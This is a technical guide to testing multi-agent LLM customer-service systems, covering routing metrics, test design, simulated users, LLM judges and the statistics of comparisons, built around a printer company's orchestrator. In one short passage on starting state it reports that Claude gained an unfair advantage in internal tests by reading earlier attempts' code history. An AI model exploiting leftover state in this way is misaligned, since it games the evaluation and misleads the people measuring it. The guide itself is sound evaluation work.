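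Testers can sometimes check for a fault between two agents without running the whole pipeline. They can give the orchestrator the customer's request and, without starting a sub-agent, read the hand-over message to see whether the orchestrator mentions that only one cartridge is missing. They can then send the billing sub-agent a message that omits this detail and see whether it asks for more information or refunds the whole order. They can also give the orchestrator a prepared reply reporting a failed refund and see whether it tells the customer. These tests take little compute, but somebody has to think of the fault first.

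Full runs are necessary for finding faults that nobody has anticipated. A tester can't write a test for a duty that no one has noticed, and must compare the whole system before and after a change to learn that two errors cancel each other out. Full runs are also the only direct way to measure s(right) and s(wrong). After a full run exposes a fault, the team can usually check the repair in an isolated test that reuses the recorded message or reply, much as AWS's developers reuse recorded prompts.

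For the printer company, the 27 failures among correctly routed requests are a good place to look for such cases. A few dozen traces can be enough to find the main kinds of failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 6 broad categories, 11 narrower ones and 26 specific labels. Random samples of 50 runs contained every broad and narrower category and about 81% of the specific labels. Poor information sharing was among the rarest labels in that study, but it repeatedly caused failures in Yu and colleagues' simulated company, where agents can't see one another's data. The printer company should therefore count its own failures before deciding which isolated tests to add.

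## Building end-to-end tests that exercise every route

A full run can expose faults only on the route it takes. If none of the printer company's test requests needs both the billing and the orders sub-agents, the team won't learn how the two work together, however often it runs the tests. The team should first list the possible routes, then find requests that exercise each one.

### List the routes

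A request to the printer company may need any combination of the three sub-agents, including none, which makes eight routes if we ignore the order they work in. A company with ten sub-agents would have 1,024 combinations, so it should list those that occur in its traffic and add any where a routing mistake would do serious harm.

Testers easily forget the route where the orchestrator delegates nothing. It should take this route when it can answer a request itself, such as "Thanks, that's all", or when it needs to ask a question first, as when a customer with two open orders says "Cancel my order". *OrchestraBench* (2026), a benchmark of simulated office workflows, has a label for tasks that need only reasoning, along with labels for calling a tool, running code and splitting the task up.

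If every request in the test set should be delegated, an orchestrator that delegates everything can score well. Anthropic had to avoid a similar bias when it tested whether its Claude chatbot searched the web at the right times. It wrote some questions that need a search, such as what the weather is, and others that don't, such as who founded Apple. Getting the balance right took many rounds of changes to the instructions and the tests.

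### Choose requests for each route

Anthropic's January 2026 guide recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures, which a team can find in its bug tracker and support queue. According to AWS's *Evaluating AI agents*, Amazon's customer-service team pairs queries from anonymised past conversations with what each customer wanted. The team then checks whether the orchestrator recognises the intent and picks the right sub-agent, and whether the system completes the task.

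A random sample can miss a rare route just as it can miss a report of a burning smell: if 1% of requests take the route, 200 random requests include none of them 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). The team would need about 300 requests to be 95% sure of seeing even one. It is cheaper to choose a set number of requests for each route and then weight the results:

overall success = sum over all routes of (share of traffic × success rate on that route)

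For example, suppose 1% of the printer company's customers need all three sub-agents, but none of the 200 test requests does. The team collects 50 such requests, and 20 of them succeed. Adding them to the original set would give 177 successes in 250, or 70.8%, which is too low because the rare route now makes up a fifth of the tests. Weighting each set by its share of customers gives 0.99 × 78.5% + 0.01 × 40% = 78.1%. The extra requests hardly affect the overall score, but they show that the system handles this route badly, with a success rate of 40% give or take 14 points.

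The shares should come from labelled traffic. The orchestrator's log is only a rough substitute, because it records where requests went, including the misroutes.

*ReLE* (2026), a system for testing Chinese language models, uses the same weighting. It tries a small sample from each category first, then runs more tests where the scores vary most. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025) describes how Pinterest samples search queries by topic. Its engineers found this impractical when people labeled the results, because each narrow topic needs many queries, but LLM labels made it practical.

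Several wordings of one request aren't independent tests. If the system can't handle a double charge, it will probably fail all five versions of the complaint about order 5530. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to correct for this by treating related questions as a cluster. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error (the typical size of the chance error in a score) was three times the uncorrected one.

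Each request also has to be fair. Anthropic says two experts should independently agree on whether a run passed. It also advises preparing a reference solution to show that the task is possible and that the checks accept a correct result. For order 5530, a tester can issue the refund by hand in the test records, write a suitable reply and run the checks on both. If a strong model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the task is probably broken.

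### Fix the starting state

Engineers often describe a software test as "given, when, then", meaning that given a starting state, when something happens, certain things must be true. For order 5530, the test records must begin with two payments of £129 and no refund. If a refund from an earlier run remains, the check for exactly one refunded payment will pass even if the billing sub-agent does nothing. The team should also run the test with a fixed date, or a request that falls within the returns period today will fall outside it next month.

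State left over from earlier runs can also help an agent. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the history of code changes from previous attempts. Shared resources can instead hurt results, as when the test machine runs out of memory and several runs fail for reasons unrelated to the agents.

Preparing a realistic starting state often takes more work than any other part of a test. AWS therefore builds a few complete applications for testing its DevOps Agent and creates many different faults in each. The printer company could likewise reuse one set of fictional customers, orders and payments for all its test requests.

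### Simulate the customer and the tools

Shu and colleagues used an LLM to simulate the user who answers the orchestrator's questions, and gave it a description of the user's goals and background. In one travel scenario, Gregory Anderson from Denver wants a return flight to Rochester, Minnesota, a hotel room and an estimate of the week's cost within a budget of $2,500. His first message asks only for a round-trip flight leaving on 23 June, so the simulated user has to bring up the rest later. The conversation ends when the simulated user considers all the goals met, or after it has taken five turns.

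Simulated customers tend to be easier to deal with than real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 LLM simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The simulators gave more information up front and complained less often when a conversation went wrong. The first message is often all that the orchestrator has when it chooses a sub-agent, so a test with unusually complete first messages will probably overstate how well the orchestrator chooses.

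*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Tests with simulated users underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

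The printer company can avoid part of the problem by using real customers' first messages and simulating only the later replies. It should also check that the simulated customer follows its instructions, since an agent can't succeed if the customer gives the wrong order number. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores simulated users on this separately from the agents they talk to.

Shu and colleagues simulated the tools too. A second LLM read each tool's description and the earlier calls, then made up a suitable result. This let them test travel agents with 52 tools without building any of them. However, a simulated tool may accept a call that the real one would reject, such as the faulty calendar call in Yu and colleagues' benchmark. Running the real tools on test records, as the printer company did, takes more work but would catch such mistakes.

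### State what must be true at the end

Each of the 90 scenarios in the benchmark by Shu and colleagues has a list of assertions, averaging about four in the mortgage domain, five in travel and seven in software. After the conversation, an LLM judge reads the full record, marks each assertion true or false, and gives a reason for each.

Gregory's scenario has four user-side assertions, about what he can observe, and five system-side ones. With the best models, all 30 travel conversations met their user-side assertions, but only 27 also met their system-side ones. In the other three, an agent missed a required step or called a tool incorrectly, but users would have seen nothing wrong.

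Assertions can be wrong. One of Gregory's has the direction of his 30 June flight home backwards, listing it as Denver to Rochester. A strict judge could fail a correct run because of this error. A reference solution would probably have exposed it.

Testers also have to decide how strictly to check an agent's steps. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) recommends requiring a specific action when a simple task has one best solution, and checking the outcome when a complex task can have several. The printer company's routing score could require a call to the billing sub-agent for order 5530, but not a fixed sequence of steps for a lost printer.

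Anthropic advises using ordinary code for every check that code can do, and an LLM for the rest. A script can confirm that the records show one refund, while an LLM judges whether the reply explains it. The LLM should be able to answer "Unknown" when it lacks evidence, instead of guessing. Anthropic also recommends partial credit for complex tasks, because a support agent that identifies the problem but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. The printer company can record these partial results separately and still count only complete successes in its 157.

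### Check the judge against people

To check whether their LLM judge was reliable, Shu and colleagues had three people assess each of 90 conversations without seeing the assertions or the judge's verdicts. They compared the majority view with the judge's on four measures in each domain. Agreement ranged from 77%, on whether the supervisor in the software scenarios had done its job, to 100% on two of the measures. Agreement on overall success was 93% for travel, 87% for mortgages and 97% for software.

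These figures look better than they are because most of the conversations succeeded. In the mortgage domain, the judge failed 3 of the 30 conversations and the people failed 1. They disagreed about 4, so they never failed the same conversation. A judge that passed every mortgage conversation would have agreed with the people 97% of the time. The software results are much more convincing because the judge failed 7 conversations, and the people failed the same 7 and one more.

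A team checking its own judge should therefore count how many human-identified failures the judge also finds. If there are few failures, the team can create more by altering successful runs, for example by removing the refund from the records.

### Separate the supervisor's score from routing accuracy

The fast classifier that Shu and colleagues built for simple requests cut the supervisor's share of the waiting time from more than 13 seconds per turn to less than one. The researchers labelled about 100 routing decisions in each of two domains and scored whole conversations as well:

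| | Travel | Mortgages |
|---|---|---|
| Routing decisions classified correctly | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Decisions that switched to a wrong agent | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Conversations that met every goal | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Conversations in which the supervisor succeeded | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The supervisor's score is perfect although about one routing decision in ten was wrong. The supervisor counts as successful if the whole conversation succeeds or if the supervisor was "reliable", a term the researchers don't define in detail. A routing mistake therefore doesn't lower the score if the conversation still ends well.

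Many of the mistakes were probably harmless, since few of them switched the conversation to a wrong agent. For instance, the classifier might have sent a simple request to the supervisor instead of straight to a sub-agent. This takes longer but can still give the right answer.

The same rule would overstate how well the printer company's orchestrator routes requests. If "reliable" means that the orchestrator routed the request correctly, the rule counts a success in all 180 correctly routed runs and also in the 4 misrouted runs that ended well. The orchestrator would score 184 out of 200, or 92%, though its routing accuracy is 90%. The score is useful for estimating how many failures to attribute to the orchestrator, but a team that wants to know how often the orchestrator chooses well has to score each routing decision directly.

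The study dates from December 2024. The product it describes has since closed to new customers, according to AWS's *Use multi-agent collaboration with Amazon Bedrock Agents*. The method doesn't depend on the product, and the researchers published their scenarios for others to use.

### Run each request several times

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much scores vary by chance by running coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings. A team that ran each version once could easily mistake a difference of that size for an improvement.

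Repeated runs also show how consistent a system is. Anthropic recommends choosing between two measures. Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, suits tools whose users can try again. Pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, suits customer service, where people expect the right result every time. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has only a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

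That calculation assumes that every task is equally hard. In one set-up that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. If the tasks had been equally hard, it would have solved fewer than 1% of them in all five attempts, but it solved 15.5% in all five and 52.9% in at least one. This suggests that the agent could solve some tasks reliably, while its success on many others depended on chance. The printer company could run each of its 43 failed requests several times to find out which fail every time and which failed by chance.

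Lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, is a poor way to reduce noise in the scores. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores still varied at a temperature of zero. In one set-up, the change also lowered the average score from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller advises against changing the temperature because doing so alters the system under test.

Running the same 200 requests many times gives a precise score for those requests, but not for customers' requests in general. *New Report*, from the US standards institute NIST, calls accuracy on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on requests in general "generalized accuracy". Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because a different set of 200 requests might have been easier or harder.

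### Work out how many requests a comparison needs

Suppose the printer company rewrites its orchestrator's instructions and tests the new version on 200 fresh requests, of which 170 succeed. The success rate has risen from 78.5% to 85%, but the rise could be due to chance. The standard error of the difference is 3.8 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 14.

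Miller gives a formula for planning such a test in advance. For two separate samples with success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of requests needed for each version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here, 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). With rates of 78.5% and 85%, n is about 550 requests per version. With only 200, the team would detect a real improvement of this size about 39% of the time.

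The team needs fewer requests if it runs both versions on the same ones, because an easy or hard request then affects both scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models on shared questions and found that, as a rule of thumb, the standard error of the difference is about the same as that of one model's score. For the printer company, that standard error is 2.9 points, so the confidence interval for the same rise runs from about 1 point to 12, which excludes zero. The team would have to write and label about 310 requests for 80% power, compared with 1,100 for two separate samples.

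A net gain of 13 is stronger evidence if fewer results changed. By the coin-toss comparison used earlier, chance alone would give a split at least as uneven as 24 improvements to 11 losses about 4% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 37 to 24 about 12% of the time. This comparison is a form of McNemar's test, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists for paired pass-or-fail results.

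Repeating each request reduces the noise further. In a worked example by Miller with 198 questions, having each model answer every question ten times lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. But if the number of runs is fixed, new requests help more than repeats, because they also average out the differences between requests. Repeats are most useful when runs are cheap and good requests are hard to find.

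A team should start testing before it has 550 requests, and it can learn a lot from one repeated scenario. When AWS improves a sub-agent, it first runs the old version seven times on the same scenario to see how much the results vary. It also decides in advance which scenarios and measures will count, so that developers aren't tempted to pick the ones that favour their change.

### Keep the trace and read it

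The team should store each trace with the final state of the records, the judge's reasons, and the versions of the model, instructions and tools. Without the versions, the team won't be able to tell later which change affected the routing.

Someone then has to read many of the traces, because a faulty test can cause a low score. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce scientific results. An Anthropic researcher found that some tasks were unclear and that the grading was too strict. For example, it rejected 96.12 when the expected answer was 96.124991. After the team fixed these problems and gave the model a less restrictive set-up, the score rose to 95%.

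The printer company's team should read all 43 failed runs and a sample of the 157 successes. The failures will show which checks are too strict, but the team needs the successes to find checks that are too lenient, such as one that accepts a refund to the wrong customer.

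## Scoring routing decisions inside a full run

The printer company keeps the trace of every run, so it can score routing without running anything again. A script finds the sub-agent that the orchestrator chose and compares it with the label. The two matched in 180 of the 200 runs. But an overall figure can hide a route that often fails, and every routing score depends on somebody's view of which route is right.

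### Reading decisions from the trace

The script lists the orchestrator's delegation calls in order, and the team decides which of them to score. In their routing test of IBM's monitoring system, Siddharth and colleagues scored routing by the agent named in the first `send_message` call, and the printer company does the same. The first decision is the easiest to label because it depends only on the customer's message, whereas later ones also depend on the sub-agents' replies. Accepting any run that calls a suitable sub-agent would be too lenient, because an orchestrator could score perfectly by calling all three sub-agents.

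A run with no delegation call needs its own category, or it will be left out of the count. Some calls shouldn't count as delegation. Ding and colleagues, for example, ignore calls to a sub-agent that only draws up a plan. The script may also have to combine several files. Each of IBM's agents writes its own log, so a tester has to join the logs to follow one request. Passing a shared trace identifier between the agents would make this easier.

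A trace that records how the orchestrator understood the request can also help explain a wrong choice. *OPENPATH* (2026) describes a trip planner whose supervisor first infers the scope of the request and whether the traveller needs wheelchair access. Its delegation matched the correct labels for 93.5% of queries and its own inferences for 97.4%. This means the supervisor usually acted on its understanding of the request, and many of its errors began with a misreading, such as taking a wish for comfort as a need for wheelchair access. Better descriptions of the sub-agents would do little to prevent such errors. The researchers had removed ambiguous queries from the test, so misreadings would probably be more common with real requests.

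### Accuracy, recall and macro-F1

The table below breaks down the printer company's first decisions. A request with several suitable sub-agents appears under the one that received it, or under the first one listed in its label if none of them did.

| Label | Requests | Sent to billing | Sent to orders | Sent to technical | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 90 | 85 | 2 | 3 | 94% |
| Orders | 70 | 3 | 67 | 0 | 96% |
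| Technical | 40 | 8 | 4 | 28 | 70% |
| All | 200 | 96 | 73 | 31 | |

Accuracy is the share of all requests that went to a suitable sub-agent, here 180 out of 200, or 90%. Recall is the same share, counting only the requests that belong to one route. Of the 40 technical requests, 28 reached the technical sub-agent, so that route has a recall of 70%, with a margin of error of about 14 points. Overall accuracy is still high because most of the requests are about billing and orders.

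Precision is the share of requests sent to a sub-agent that belonged there. The technical sub-agent received 31 requests, and 28 of them were technical, so its precision is 90%. The F1 score combines precision and recall and is low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives 0.79 for the technical route. The billing route scores 0.91 and the orders route 0.94. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the three, 0.88, so each route counts equally however many requests it has.

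Accuracy and macro-F1 can differ much more when one type of request dominates. IBM's test, published in November 2026, had 351 requests, of which 289 were for mapping one data schema to another, 30 for database queries, 29 for charts and 3 for pruning stored monitoring data. An LLM router scored 0.943 for accuracy but 0.827 for macro-F1. A router that sent every request to the schema-mapping agent would score 0.82 for accuracy but only 0.23 for macro-F1, because its F1 would be 0.90 on that route and zero on the other three.

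Per-route recall also helped locate a fault in IBM's deployed orchestrator, which applies keyword rules first and asks the LLM only if no rule matches. Almost all the schema-mapping requests begin with "map", which a rule matches. But many of the database requests begin with phrases such as "Show me", and the rules send some of those to the charting agent. The LLM would have routed most of these correctly.

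Macro-F1 has its own weakness, because very small groups can change it a lot. The three pruning requests determine a quarter of IBM's score. If a router misrouted one of those three and made no other mistakes, its score would drop from 1.00 to about 0.95. Siddharth and colleagues consider three requests too few for a separate recall figure, and testers should always give the number of requests behind each recall figure.

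A router can also fail on a group of requests that spans several routes. *OrchestraBench* includes a small routing test of 26 cases, in which a keyword router scored 62%. It correctly routed all 16 cases whose keywords fitted the request, and none of the 10 whose keywords were missing or misleading. A router that compared the full description with examples of each route, without using an LLM, got all 10 right. Those 10 cases were designed to defeat keyword matching, so the result shows how a keyword router fails, but not how often it would fail in practice. The printer company could similarly tag requests that mention money but need a repair, and report recall on them separately.

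### Requests that need several sub-agents

Suppose a printer is lost in the post, and the label requires both the orders and the billing sub-agents. The orchestrator calls orders and technical. It has chosen one of the two sub-agents it needed and one it didn't, which gives these scores:

- **Exact match** is 0, because the two sets differ.
- **Coverage**, the recall for a single request, is 1/2.
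- **Precision** is also 1/2.
- **Jaccard similarity**, the number of sub-agents in both sets divided by the number in either, is 1/3.

Exact match penalises a missing sub-agent and an unnecessary one equally, though a missing agent can make the task impossible while an extra one may only add cost. *Set-Valued Routing for Language-Model Agent Systems* (Bala and Shah, 2026) therefore also reports how often the chosen set includes every required agent and how many extra agents it contains. In one experiment, a router with 12 available agents selected those whose relevance score passed a threshold. Lowering the threshold and adding a small penalty for costly agents raised the share of requests with every required agent from 74% to 92%, but also raised the number of extra agents per request from 0.03 to 0.24.

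A good routing score doesn't guarantee good answers. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (Kim, Lee and Cheon, 2026) reports tests of a Korean system that explains medical check-up results. Each of the 120 test queries combined two to four requirements, such as reviewing a blood pressure trend and recommending lifestyle changes. The orchestrator chose exactly the labelled set of agents for 113 queries (94.2%). The queries needed 277 agent runs in total, and the published precision of 0.979 and recall of 0.989 imply that the orchestrator missed about 3 of these runs and added about 6 unnecessary ones.

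For comparison, the researchers limited the same system to one agent per query. This restricted system could match the labelled set for at most one query, and its recall was 0.33. Yet an LLM judge gave its answers an average of 1.695 out of 2, compared with 1.797 for the full system. The restricted system made serious errors, such as stating a wrong test value, in 18 answers, and the full system made them in 16. The full system invented fewer numbers but more often misreported whether a result was normal or the direction of a trend.

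Routing every part of a query correctly helped. The full system scored higher on usefulness and on covering every requirement, and two human evaluators each preferred its answers about two-thirds of the time. But Kim and colleagues state that their routing figures don't measure answer quality. The test also left out small talk, hospital searches and requests the system should refuse, so the 94.2% applies only to queries made up of several health questions.

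### Order, and whether to delegate at all

In longer tasks, the order of the sub-agents can matter too. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the sequence of agents in a run with a reference sequence. The score is based on the longest series of agents that appears in both in the same order, allowing gaps. If the reference is orders, billing, orders and the orchestrator calls only orders and billing, that series has two entries. Precision is 2/2, recall is 2/3 and the F1 score is 0.80.

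One study tested models as orchestrators of seven sub-agents on 679 tasks. A task counted as completed only if every checkpoint in it was right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the reference sequences most closely, scoring 85, but completed 29% of the tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 81 and completed 44%. Both models directed the same sub-agents, so the difference in completion probably comes from something the sequences don't include, such as the content of the messages. Claude also got more of the individual checkpoints right (61% against 53%), so its errors must have been spread over more tasks.

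Zhu and colleagues add four measures at what they call the orchestrator level:

- **Step success** is the share of checkpoints that are right. It also depends on how well the sub-agents work.
- **Exception handling** compares the orchestrator's response to a deliberately inserted fault, such as a network time-out, with a reference response, such as trying again.
- **Faithfulness** is the share of words from the previous checkpoint that the orchestrator includes in its next message.
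- **Consistency** is the similarity in meaning between the whole run and a reference run, as measured by a text-embedding model.

The faithfulness score could help the printer company find hand-over messages that omit an order number, though copying irrelevant words also raises it. The consistency score is less useful because it stayed between 74 and 84 for every model, while the share of completed tasks ranged from 7% to 44%.

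None of these measures directly shows whether the orchestrator should have delegated in the first place. Ding and colleagues calculate two error rates for this. The under-delegation rate is the share of tasks needing a sub-agent for which the orchestrator called none. The over-delegation rate is the share of tasks needing no sub-agent for which it called one. If an orchestrator called no sub-agent for 9 of the benchmark's 89 tasks that need delegation, its under-delegation rate would be 10%. If it delegated 11 of the 77 that don't, its over-delegation rate would be 14%. The two rates are best read together, because an orchestrator can reduce either to zero by always or never delegating.

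### Choosing among many capable agents

When many agents could do a job, testers sometimes rank them and count how often the orchestrator picks one of the top k. If an orchestrator delegates 50 times and picks the top-ranked agent 15 times and the second- or third-ranked agent 10 times, its top-1 score is 30% and its top-3 score is 50%. These scores mean little without the rates expected by chance, which would be 10% and 30% with ten agents to choose from.

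Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this measure in *DecisionBench* to study how orchestrators' choices change with how much they know about the available agents. Each of 11 models from seven companies took a turn as the orchestrator and could send work to the other ten, its peers. A peer saw only the message the orchestrator wrote for it. The tasks came from three benchmarks: GAIA (general research and reasoning), τ-bench (customer service) and BFCL (calling software functions). Each model attempted 425 tasks under five conditions, for a total of 23,375 task instances.

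In the baseline condition, the orchestrator had only its peers' names. In three others, its instructions also described the peers' strengths and weaknesses, and it could look up a fuller profile of each one. The descriptions came from published claims, from statistics on earlier test runs, or from two LLM judges who had read those runs. In the fifth condition, the orchestrator could look up the statistics, but its instructions did not include them.

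| Information about the peers | Scored delegations | Sent to the top-ranked peer | Change in task quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 339 | 14.2% | – |
| Published claims, in the instructions | 227 | 7.5% | −0.5 points |
| Statistics, in the instructions | 250 | 20.8% | −1.0 points |
| Judges' summaries, in the instructions | 233 | 15.5% | −0.8 points |
| Statistics, on request only | 122 | 29.5% | +0.1 points |

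None of the changes in quality was statistically significant. Gao and colleagues conclude that a test of quality alone would have missed real differences in how the orchestrators routed work. They recommend letting orchestrators look up information about their peers instead of putting it in the instructions.

### Testing that conclusion

The orchestrators delegated so seldom that a quality score could hardly have detected the difference in routing. In the baseline, they made 0.41 calls per task on GAIA, 0.17 on BFCL and 0.02 on τ-bench. With statistics on request, the rates were even lower and imply about 380 calls in 4,675 task instances. If the top-1 score rose from 14.2% to 29.5% for all of those calls, about 60 more went to the top-ranked peer than would have at the baseline rate. Even if every one of those 60 had turned a failure into a success, average quality would have risen by only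 1.3 points, which is within the 95% confidence interval for that condition (−1.4 to +1.7 points).

The experiment shows that quality can stay flat while routing scores change, but not that the routing improved in a way that would matter if delegation were common. Gao and colleagues mention the low delegation rates as a possible reason for the flat quality.

With statistics available on request, the orchestrators' score doubled from the baseline because they made far fewer bad choices, even though they also made fewer good ones. About 36 of 122 scored delegations went to the top-ranked peer, compared with about 48 of 339 in the baseline. This may still be an improvement, since it avoids unnecessary calls. The change may be partly due to an instruction, present in every condition except the baseline, not to delegate when the likely gain was too small. The fairest test of on-request information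 is therefore a comparison with the condition that put the same statistics in the instructions, where the score was 20.8%. With so few delegations, the difference between those two scores could plausibly be due to chance.

The top-ranked peer may also not have been the best choice. To rank the peers for a delegation, a program used simple rules to infer which of seven skills the orchestrator had mostly been using, then looked up each peer's pass rate for that skill in earlier tests. Some of those rates are based on very few tasks. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, passed 9 of 11 tasks involving company policy. Outside the baseline, the program assigned 83% of the scored delegations to one skill, the correct use of tools, which is its default for tool calls that fit no other category. This category is so broad that a ranking based on it is weak evidence of which peer should do a particular piece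 of work.

Two of the conditions gave the orchestrators the same pass rates that the researchers used to rank the peers, and those two had the highest top-1 scores. An orchestrator that followed the pass rates would score well even if they were a poor guide. The orchestrators given published claims had different information, which may be one reason they scored below chance.

The best evidence that routing affected quality comes from Gemini 3 Flash on GAIA. When it could request statistics, its top-1 score rose from 11% to 33% and its task quality from 40.6% to 57.1%. But this was the largest gain in the experiment, each combination ran only once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse on GAIA in all four conditions with extra information. Repeating the Gemini runs would be a good first step toward establishing the effect.

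### The estimated headroom

Gao and colleagues also estimate how much quality would rise if the orchestrators delegated perfectly. They put the gain at 27 points on GAIA, 15 on τ-bench and 31 on BFCL. The calculation assumes that the orchestrator hands over each whole task in a single call to the peer with the best record in the main skill. It then makes three further assumptions:

1. The peer succeeds as often as it did on the earlier tasks involving that skill.
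2. The hand-over message leaves out nothing the peer needs.
3. Planning the delegation and using the reply cost nothing.

The researchers tested the second assumption by lowering the peers' success rates. If the peers achieved only 70% of their earlier rates, the gains would shrink to 15 points on GAIA, 6 on τ-bench and 19 on BFCL. Choosing the peer with the highest measured rate adds a further bias, because a small sample will make some peers look better than they are. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out any extra gain from dividing a task among several peers.

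Much of the possible improvement comes from weak models handing their work to strong ones. On GAIA, MiniMax-M2.5 would rise from 17% to 80%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, already at about 93%, would gain almost nothing. A company could get much of that improvement without any routing by replacing the weak model. To measure what better routing would add, testers need to rerun the tasks with an oracle router, which always picks the agent labelled best.

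### Who decides the correct route

Each of these studies defines a correct route differently. In IBM's test, the program that generated the requests also assigned the labels. Ding and colleagues' annotators followed two principles: run as much work as possible in parallel, and keep bulky search results away from the main agent. An orchestrator can therefore finish a task well on its own and still count as under-delegating.

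Bala and Shah's labels come from applying written rules to real chatbot requests. The researchers call them reference sets because another company could reasonably divide the work differently. Given descriptions of the 12 agents but no labelled examples, GPT-4o matched the reference set exactly for only 19% of requests, often choosing a plausible set other than the one the rules produced. A smaller model trained on 2,400 labelled requests matched it for 73%. The trained model had learned the conventions behind the labels, so its higher score doesn't show that its choices would produce better results.

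For most companies, the best judges are people who know what the sub-agents can do and what company policy allows, though they will still disagree. The three linguists in *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* rated each candidate tool as the best option, also valid or not applicable. Their agreement was 0.68, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They mostly agreed on which tools were relevant but often disagreed on which was best, for instance when two email programs could do the same job, so the researchers accepted any tool that at least two of the three considered valid.

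Standard recall and F1 scores can understate a router's performance when a request has several acceptable answers. If any one of three tools would meet the user's need and the router picks one of them, recall is 1/3 and F1 is 0.50, as if the request had needed all three. This probably explains part of the low F1 scores in that study, where the better routing method scored 44% to 46% on real requests even though 60% of them received at least one valid tool. Each label should state whether the orchestrator needs any one of the listed sub-agents or all of them, and the script should score the two cases differently.

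Labels can also accept too many agents. In the same study, 19% of the router's choices on the full catalogue were general-purpose agents when a more specific agent should have handled the request. If annotators mark a general-purpose agent as valid for almost every request, the score will no longer show these errors.

### When labels and outcomes disagree

In the printer company's test, the labels didn't match the outcomes in 31 of the 200 runs. Four misrouted requests succeeded, and 27 correctly routed ones failed.

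If a request scored as misrouted still succeeds, the label may be too narrow. The team should read the trace to see which sub-agent did the work. If the orchestrator's first choice completed the task properly, the team should consider adding it to the label. Success alone isn't enough reason to add it, because the route may have been slow or expensive, or may have given a sub-agent customer data it shouldn't see. In all four of the printer company's cases, the first sub-agent returned the request and the orchestrator then tried a suitable one. The labels were right, so the four runs still count as misroutes and accuracy stays at 90%.

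Whenever the team changes a label, it should rescore the stored runs of every version it is comparing. Otherwise a new version could score better just because the team had examined its errors more closely. It also helps if the person reviewing the label doesn't know which version produced the run.

Some benchmarks combine routing and outcomes in a single number. Ding and colleagues multiply the average benefit of delegation by the F1 score for matching the annotators' plan, so a system that does well by an unexpected route gets less credit. This makes sense if the plan reflects rules that the system must follow, but not if it is just one of several good ways to do the job. Keeping the two scores separate, as the printer company does, lets the team see which one a change has affected.

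For a few of the 27 failures counted as correctly routed, the label may name a sub-agent that lacks the necessary tool. For the rest, a suitable sub-agent received the request, so the team has to check the hand-over message and the tool calls that followed it in the trace.

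## Telling routing failures from tool-use failures

Of the printer company's 43 failed runs, 16 began with an unsuitable sub-agent and 27 with a suitable one. Some of the 27 may not be tool-use failures, because a suitable sub-agent can also fail when the orchestrator tells it too little or a payment system is down. To find out what went wrong in those runs, somebody has to read the traces and apply the same rules to each one.

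### Classifying a run

The tester first confirms that the run failed and that the label is right, then reads the trace from the start and answers six questions in order. If the run never recovered from the first "no", the tester uses that answer to classify the failure.

1. **Did the orchestrator choose a suitable sub-agent?** A customer asks why a cancelled order is still on their card statement. The orchestrator picks the orders sub-agent, which confirms the cancellation, and nobody refunds the payment. The class is *wrong sub-agent*.
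2. **Did the hand-over message give the sub-agent what it needed?** A customer wants a parcel sent to their office, but not before Monday. The orchestrator passes on the address without the date. The class is *poor hand-over message*.
3. **Did the sub-agent choose the right tool?** The orders sub-agent should change a delivery address, but it cancels the order and tells the customer to place it again. The class is *wrong tool*.
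4. **Did it give the tool the right arguments?** The billing sub-agent should refund a £15 delivery charge, but it enters the full price of the printer. The class is *wrong arguments*.
5. **Did the tool work?** The remote check times out, and the technical sub-agent can't diagnose the printer. The class is *tool error*.
6. **Did the agents use the result properly?** The tracking tool shows that a neighbour took the parcel in, but the orders sub-agent tells the customer it is lost. The class is *correct result ignored*.

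A run can also succeed after the orchestrator first calls the wrong sub-agent. If the technical sub-agent hands back a billing question and the orchestrator then calls billing, the run is a *recovered misroute*. It lowers routing accuracy but shouldn't be counted as a failure.

The order of the questions matters because one mistake often leads to another. In the simulated company of Yu and colleagues, agents sometimes searched for an existing record using the wrong identifier field, failed to find it and created a new record. A tester who started from the end of the trace would first see the wrong tool, "create" instead of "update". Reading from the start shows that the first mistake was a wrong argument in the search. It isn't always this clear which mistake caused a failure, and tools that attribute failures automatically from logs have the same difficulty.

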